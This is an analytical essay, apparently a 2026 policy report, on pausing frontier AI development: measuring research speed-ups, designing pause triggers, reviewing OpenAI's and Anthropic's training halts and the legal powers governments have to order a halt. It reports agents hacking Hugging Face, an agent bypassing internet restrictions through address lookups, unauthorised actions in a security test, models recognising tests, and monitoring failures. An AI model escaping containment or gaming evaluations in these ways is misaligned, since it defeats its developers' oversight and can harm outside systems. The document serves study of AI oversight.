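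Their other principle is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This argument goes further than the case for a halt examined so far, in which solving alignment removes the reason to stop. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said its details will matter a lot. He and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

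### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the speed of research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

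Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this figure. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

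METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff who answered informal polls thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

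The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

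Other researchers can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could show other developers how to go faster.

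The evidence suggests that research at Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is too imprecise to serve as a trigger by itself. If developers had agreed to stop at 1.5 times the old rate, the estimate of 1.9 would require a halt and the estimate of 1.4 would not. A threshold in words can be just as imprecise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to capabilities, refers to "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

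### How a trigger can come too late

A test stops being useful as a trigger when models reach its ceiling. A model that solves 98 of 100 problems may be at its limit or may be able to solve far harder ones, and its score is the same either way. Evaluators then have to build a harder test while capability keeps growing. If the dangerous level lies between the old test's ceiling and the first results on the new one, a developer can cross it without warning from either test.

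Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because models outgrow benchmarks quickly. But perplexity is also limited, because nobody knows how much of any text is unpredictable. Suppose the lowest achievable log-perplexity on OpenAI's data were 0.60. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would then have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. The two steps look the same on a chart, but the second could bring a much larger gain in ability.

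Tests of behaviour can also fail if the model recognises them. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test will pass, however capable it is. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

Even a sound test takes time to run and interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the mid-July date it had assessed. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

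The delay between crossing a threshold and stopping matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, needs two months to interpret the results and takes another month to decide. In the worst case, it stops six months after crossing the threshold. If research has doubled in speed, the developer makes as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year, so the threshold must be set at least that much progress below the level people fear.

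### Whether to stop early or wait for a trigger

Supporters of a conditional pause would let development continue until a model meets an agreed danger condition. Researchers would then have stronger models to study, and the evidence of danger would be clearer. That could increase political will and make the pause last longer, so alignment researchers might have more time in total even though the pause began later. People are also more likely to support a rule that doesn't yet require anyone to stop what they are doing.

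Carlsmith's view of what is feasible strengthens this case. He thinks a large coalition of countries could keep dangerous AI from being built for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. If a halt can last only a few years, it makes sense to use them when research is most productive. In September, Pachocki gave another reason for moving quickly, which is that people will need powerful aligned systems to defend against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that, in the same month, he also wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has safety standards.

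Supporters of an early pause reply that stopping too soon does much less harm than stopping too late. On Carlsmith's figures, an unnecessary year of delay adds less than one percentage point of risk, both for civilisation and for the average living person. They also distrust a plan that waits for a late signal. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An unconditional rule is also simpler and gives developers fewer tests to dispute or game through training. Countries often need years to negotiate a treaty, so the conditions for a pause might be met before anyone could act on them.

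An early pause has dangers that this comparison leaves out. Less cautious developers could catch up, and capability could jump when the pause ends, as Bostrom warns. Carlsmith also worries that badly judged restraint could produce a political backlash with no gain in safety, which would make a second attempt harder.

The argument for waiting depends on the trigger, and the 2026 record is discouraging for triggers that require proof of danger. Anthropic gave its assessment of its July models in August, but METR's doubts about that assessment did not appear until November. A conditional pause is easier to defend if it applies whenever a developer lacks a convincing safety case, because a test that has reached its ceiling would then count against the developer. Under that rule, the pause might start quite soon, given what OpenAI says about monitoring, and the two camps would have less to disagree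 about.

### Rules for starting again

Many proposals focus on prohibition, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". He thinks a regime also needs "green-lighting", a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. The rules should apply again at each new level of capability, and he considers it misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes unchanged. Developers should also have a realistic way to satisfy the rules, and he expects governments to be less willing to adopt a ban that doesn't provide one.

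A fixed date is the simplest way to end a halt. Anthropic used one when it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, although it said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. A date limits the losses from a halt and reassures opponents, but a model doesn't become safe just because time passes. A milestone such as Pachocki's is better for safety if someone defines it before the halt begins, when nobody yet knows whose model it will delay.

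Even if researchers meet the milestone, they will have tested the new monitor only on models within the limit, and they would be relying on it for models that exceed the limit. They should therefore raise the limit one modest step at a time and repeat the test after each. The evidence for restarting also has to address the reason for stopping. If developers halted because models had learned to recognise tests, better scores on similar tests would not show that the problem was fixed. It would be more persuasive if the monitor caught misbehaviour that researchers had secretly trained into a model.

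Someone must also judge the evidence. Within one country, a company could show its safety case to a neutral regulator that keeps the details from competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival powers, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of passing on technical secrets that could speed up any hidden project. The rivals could share their technology openly, but then the leader would give up its lead. Or they could approve nothing, which would leave no safe way to end the halt.

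A halt may also have to end because it is failing. Carlsmith would let the safety standards change if unapproved projects were catching up, since holding back the more careful developers would then achieve less. This is reasonable, but it gives anyone who wants to resume a motive to accuse others of cheating. The parties should therefore also agree in advance how much evidence of cheating would justify resuming.

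## Checking whether a company can stop itself

A trigger is useful only if a company will act on it even when stopping means losing money and competitive position. Before 2026, there was little evidence about whether any company would. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause OpenAI announced in August as its first halt to any AI development over safety concerns. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some frontier work twice. In every case, the company itself decided when to stop and what to exempt, and kept control over when to resume.

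| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Length | When the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Other training | Several weeks | 31 August |
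| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security testing | At most 11 days, until 1 October | 25 September (start), 23 October (end) |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks, until January | 26 October (share prospectus), 30 November (essay) |

### OpenAI's summer pause

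In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. When OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, it shut down the service that ran code for its training jobs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

OpenAI published its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August 2026. After the incident, its staff worked through the research jobs one by one and restarted each when it met new security rules. They moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Unlike an outside inspector, a company knows what its jobs are for and can prioritize the work that a halt is supposed to protect.

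OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The announcement implied that this pause had ended, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards. OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

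The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also describes a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials when run without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This evidence addresses the reason for stopping, but it covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about, and another agent got around the company's restrictions about three weeks later.

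### OpenAI's September pause, and how it ended

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. The agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A month earlier, the company had described new controls to prevent a single compromised job from gaining such access.

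The means of stopping the run also failed. Under the monitoring system OpenAI announced in August, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The consequences seem to have been minor, but stopping one run is the easiest part of a much larger halt, so the delay is a bad sign for anyone relying on one.

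OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in the summer. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also abandoned the model involved.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that that pause ended on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. For those three weeks, the public had no way to know that training had resumed.

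The length of the pause is also uncertain. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI counts 11 days, so the count starts on 20 September, when the company stopped the affected run. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt the rest of the training on or just after 25 September. If he is right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

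OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents discovered previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they exposed and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes even for those.

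OpenAI classifies behaviour like the agent's as misalignment, and its training was already penalising that behaviour correctly, but the announced conditions for resuming were about containment. A security team can close a gap in a network within days, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a model stop looking for gaps. A plan that defers alignment may need a halt that lasts until the model's behaviour is fixed, however long that takes. OpenAI has not yet attempted such a halt, though it expects to have to pause again.

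Late in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Cancelling a release costs revenue, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for research.

### Anthropic's summer pause

In mid-August, four days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic seemed to be taking the opposite approach. It said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

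At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. It followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic held back the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. It also built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

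These dates suggest that some training was on hold, or had only just resumed, when Anthropic called a pause unnecessary. Both can be true, because pausing some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing a model. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's public position in mid-August would have misunderstood what was happening inside the company. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents, which is different from checking when the pause began and ended.

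### The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. This was the company's second halt, and it did not follow an incident. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his essay.

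Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it is moving more than 100 others. These transfers may slow capability growth more than the delay does, because the delayed run can start in January with everyone ready, while researchers who have moved to safety are no longer working on capabilities.

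In the same essay, Amodei described the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capability research. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and the company presents it as an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety and security research can start sooner, once staff have confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei sees the rule as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and would like the law to require a longer wait.

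The effect on speed is small, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research x times as fast as its predecessor did, the wait costs

14 · (1 − 1/x) days

of progress at the new speed. For a model that speeds up research by 10%, the cost is about 1.3 days. For one that doubles the speed, it is seven. The rule therefore has most effect after a large jump in ability, which is when people most need time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks may still be too short, given how long METR's review of Anthropic's July models took.

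### What remains of Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a work of fiction, quotes the obligation that replaced it. If Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead.

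Semafor reported at the time that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development. Amodei's essay gives the reasoning more fully. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits would be great, and he believes people can build AI safely. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI includes his qualification that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

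RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, frames this position as a bet. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if a rival does. A company that believes this will not stop alone, even though it sees a 20% chance of disaster. The argument depends on the company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, which it has an obvious reason to overestimate. The argument also applies only to a halt long enough for a rival to take the lead. A shorter halt, which is roughly what version 3.0 still requires, would reduce the company's lead but keep it in first place.

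The promised halt can therefore last no longer than Anthropic's lead, which by Amodei's account is a few months over US rivals at most. If Anthropic is level or behind, the promise requires no delay. The old pledge had no such limit, but Anthropic was also more likely to abandon it under pressure. The new promise may be more useful than the old one if Anthropic keeps it, but people should not count on it for the years of restraint that Carlsmith thinks alignment might need.

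Amodei's promise to stop altogether has a different weakness. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. Without that answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

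Amodei's promise to stop is also limited to the case where he concludes that safe AI is impossible. If automated researchers disappoint, he is more likely to conclude that safe AI is possible but will take longer than hoped, and his promise doesn't commit the company to anything in that case. The six-week delay is a better guide to how Anthropic would act in that case, because the company waited when it judged that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next model.

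OpenAI can also change its commitments. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the danger levels at which it must add safeguards, was the basis for the restrictions on Astra. When OpenAI announced the summer pause, it was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The old text badly needed revision because it was written when the dangers it addressed were still theoretical. But a company that can revise its standards during a pause can also lower them to end the pause.

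### How much the pauses prove

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's summer pause a positive sign. She uses "pacing" to mean companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. All four halts are evidence that companies will sometimes take that time. Both companies were preparing to go public when they stopped training in the summer, and neither could be sure the other would wait. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its frontier research were great, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

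The pressures on a company don't all favour speed. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Anthropic's delay apparently didn't alarm investors, since its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. But the stock was also joining major indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, as techtrenches.dev points out. If investors did welcome the delay, they may have valued caution or expected six weeks to make little difference.

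After the summer's announcements, the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon criticized the earlier pauses, hoping that next time companies would slow down before they lost control of anything. By Amodei's account, Anthropic did this with its delay.

However, the halts were short. Six weeks is roughly 3% of the four-year delay that was best in Bostrom's example of rapid safety progress. A company can get through a few weeks by reassigning its staff and chips, and it can keep selling its products. But during a halt of a year or more, which no leading developer is known to have tried, rivals would release better models and customers could leave.

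The companies also chose what counted as a pause. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had two newly trained internal models to work on and could have delayed pretraining for six weeks without losing much, if it had enough other uses for its chips.

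The most serious criticism is that outsiders cannot check any of this. Techtrenches.dev observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that nobody will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and it has not said that anyone will check which jobs use the new model during those two weeks.

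The best evidence that Anthropic did delay something is its share prospectus. In the version it filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Techtrenches.dev accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so he did not invent the delay for the essay.

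But the prospectus supports only part of his account. According to techtrenches.dev, the company explained the delay there as protection against theft of the weights, while Amodei also cites alignment. The company listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A legal duty to be truthful about a delay also does not oblige anyone to keep to it. Investors who bought shares could sue over a false date, but they would have little reason to sue if training resumed too soon.

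Jacob Young, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, expects that an insider would expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure is a real deterrent when a company has made a clear public statement and many employees know the facts. It is a weaker one when the statement is vague, because staff may disagree about whether anyone has broken it. This is a particular problem for the 14-day wait, since an employee would have to judge whether a colleague's experiment was really about safety.

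Independent evaluators could make better checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access like an employee's. An evaluator with the data on training compute that METR examined at Anthropic could see whether a large run had stopped. But METR's visit ended on 29 October, just before the pretraining delay began. According to thezvi, the companies have also not provided everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they want to protect their technical secrets. Companies should find it easier to share records of training jobs than research ideas, because an evaluator can confirm that a run has stopped without learning what made it work.

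For the worked model, these halts justify a fairly high probability that a leading company will stop some of its work for a few weeks when it finds a danger it knows how to fix. They provide little evidence about whether a company would halt for a year over a problem with no known solution. People inside the companies seem to agree that individual decisions are not enough. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Pachocki called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

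### A checklist for a company's promise to stop

1. **Which activities stop?** The promise should name them, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use of new models for capability research. If the company can move the same chips and staff to another way of raising capability, the halt will achieve much less.
2. **What sets it off?** A written condition that an outsider could apply is better than a promise to stop if executives change their minds. It should cover the case in which alignment tools are merely late.
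3. **Can staff carry it out quickly?** The company should practise stopping its largest runs and publish how long it took. An automatic stop needs a person with clear authority to act if it fails.
4. **How long could it last?** A promise that expires when rivals catch up is worth only as much time as the company's lead. For anything longer, the company should explain how it would pay its staff and investors' bills while its products age.
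5. **What ends it, and who decides?** The company should settle the evidence for restarting before it stops, and someone who doesn't profit from restarting should judge it. If the original problem was misalignment, better containment is not enough.
6. **Who outside can see it happening?** An evaluator should be able to inspect job records during the halt and report its start and end promptly. A later announcement by the company is much weaker evidence.
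7. **How easily can the company change the promise?** It should give public notice and reasons before any change takes effect, and no change should shorten a halt already in progress.
8. **What happens if it breaks the promise?** Staff who report a breach need protection, and someone needs the power to impose a penalty. If the only cost is embarrassment, the promise is likely to fail when keeping it becomes expensive.

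## Checking whether a government can order a halt

A halt that lasts longer than a few weeks, or that covers a company unwilling to stop, would probably need a government with the legal power to order it. That power has four parts, and a law can grant one without the others:

1. seeing what a developer is doing, including with models it has not released;
2. blocking the release of a model;
3. blocking a training run;
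4. stopping a developer from using a model internally for capability research.

Officials cannot stop a training run they don't know about, so they need a way to learn about training runs before they can use any other power to order a halt. A government that wants to give alignment researchers more time needs the power to stop training and internal research, because a ban on release does little to slow capability growth.

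### What existing law allows

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier language models. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. That is a serious penalty, but a company that expected to win the AI race might pay it.

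These powers are weaker before a model reaches the market, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before then. A developer could probably train a model in California and use it for months to help design its successor without coming under the Commission's authority, as long as it offered neither model in Europe. The Commission might reply that the Act expects developers to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, but it would have to argue this in court, and such an expectation is much weaker than an express power to stop a training run. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that even the duty to report incidents depends partly on interpretation.

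In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency laws. Such laws give officials part of the first power and none of the others. Anthropic supported the three laws because it thought the dangers were still too unclear for stricter rules.

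SB 53 helps with one problem from the previous section, that companies can break their promises without penalty. A large developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework included a promise to stop training under certain conditions, California could fine the company for continuing. But the company chooses what to promise and can later amend it, and the fine is tiny for a frontier developer. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces.

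The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board.

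Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's board, so the accord doesn't even give officials access to their findings.

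| | See | Block release | Block training | Stop internal research use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly for models on the EU market | Yes, within the EU | No express power | No express power |
| California SB 53 | In part | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In part, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In part | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |

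None of these measures clearly lets a government stop a training run or the internal use of a model for research. A president might try to adapt emergency powers written for other purposes, but that use is untested, so a plan should not depend on it.

The worked model gave a government's ability to enforce a halt a probability of 0.8, which looks much too high under present law. If the other three conditions stay at 0.8 and s stays at 0.7, this probability must reach about 0.87 for deferral to match restraint worth 0.85. At 0.3, deferral would be worth only about 0.82. But restraint now would depend on the same missing legal powers, so their absence is a stronger argument for new laws than for either plan.

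### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals have moved from regulating the release of models towards regulating research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent experts would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block deployment of any model that failed. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

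By 30 November he was asking for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. They would also report serious incidents. Officials would learn about a model before its release, while they could still affect how the company uses it.
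2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, which covers all three of the blocking powers.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision. Regulators would then depend less on what companies choose to report.
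4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

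The fifth principle fits deferral best because it would let a regulator act when safety had failed to keep up. The second would require the regulator to find an unacceptable risk, which is hard to do when alignment research is late but nothing has gone wrong.

Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts that they would be effective. A company could satisfy the letter of the rules with a report that revealed little. He would like Anthropic to explain how a law could prevent this.

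### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. A simple model shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the ability, C, of the newest model the developer may use. If every new model must wait τ days, then

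dC/dt = k · C(t − τ)

where k measures how strongly ability feeds back into research. Ability then grows exponentially at a rate λ that satisfies λ = k · e^(−λτ). The table gives the resulting doubling times in days.

| Doubling time with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 129 | 157 | 172 |
| 30 | 39 | 60 | 72 |
| 7 | 14 | 29 | 37 |

A 90-day wait would slow a moderate feedback loop by less than a third but a very fast one by about four fifths. Legislators could therefore adopt it before they know how fast automated research will become, since it would cause little delay if the loop turned out to be slow. The model overestimates the effect when people still do much of the research, because the wait would not slow them.

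Even in the bottom row, ability would double every 37 days. The wait slows growth but would nearly halt it only if the agency extended the wait. A statute would have to specify what evidence justifies an extension and how long one can last.

It would also have to define "much more capable". If the wait applied only after a large jump, a developer could train a series of slightly better models and use each one immediately. Measuring every model against the last model that completed a wait would close this loophole.

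### Bills before Congress

Amodei's principles are an outline, and the draft law Anthropic circulated earlier was more modest. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said some ideas, including those on pacing, were too new to put into legislative language.

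The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would mainly give the government more information. Large developers would have to explain how they weigh risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on those risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that some incidents would count as critical even if they did no harm, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. But it finds that the government could act only on large events. A slow failure of alignment research might never cause such an event.

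The bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants faster reporting on automated research in particular. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly disclosures and a report within four business days of any material change. The four-day requirement matters more because Anthropic finished training two internal models within about two months in the autumn.

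Congress may become more willing to act in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House could still oppose any bill. For now, deferring alignment depends on powers that no American government has and that Congress may not grant in time.

### Preparing under uncertainty

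The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests how legislators could prepare without first settling how dangerous automated research is. In August 2026 it published a report on the subject, which Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

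- they target only development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- they slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- they cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
- they don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries;
- they don't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

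A power to stop a training run does well on the third criterion because it imposes little burden until someone uses it, whereas a compulsory wait imposes some burden from the first day. Both do well on the fourth criterion if they bind every frontier company, since a careful company that waits voluntarily loses ground to one that doesn't. The fifth criterion is the hardest for any blocking power to meet.

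Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how AI progress happens and how far they have automated their research. They would leave most of this voluntary, but the law would require companies to disclose information about risk management, incidents and the principles that models are trained to follow. It would also protect whistleblowers. These measures would help people recognise a shortfall, which was s in the worked model, but would not enable anyone to order a halt.

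Fist and colleagues also want to improve the state's capacity to understand automated research and respond to it. A regulator with strong powers but few experts would have to accept or reject a company's safety case without being able to assess it. METR's study of Anthropic, which took about 27 person-weeks, gives a rough idea of the staff required. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would take about 13 full-time staff. That is a small number for a government, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that AI companies want to hire. This work would also measure only how fast research is going, so testing safeguards would require more staff.

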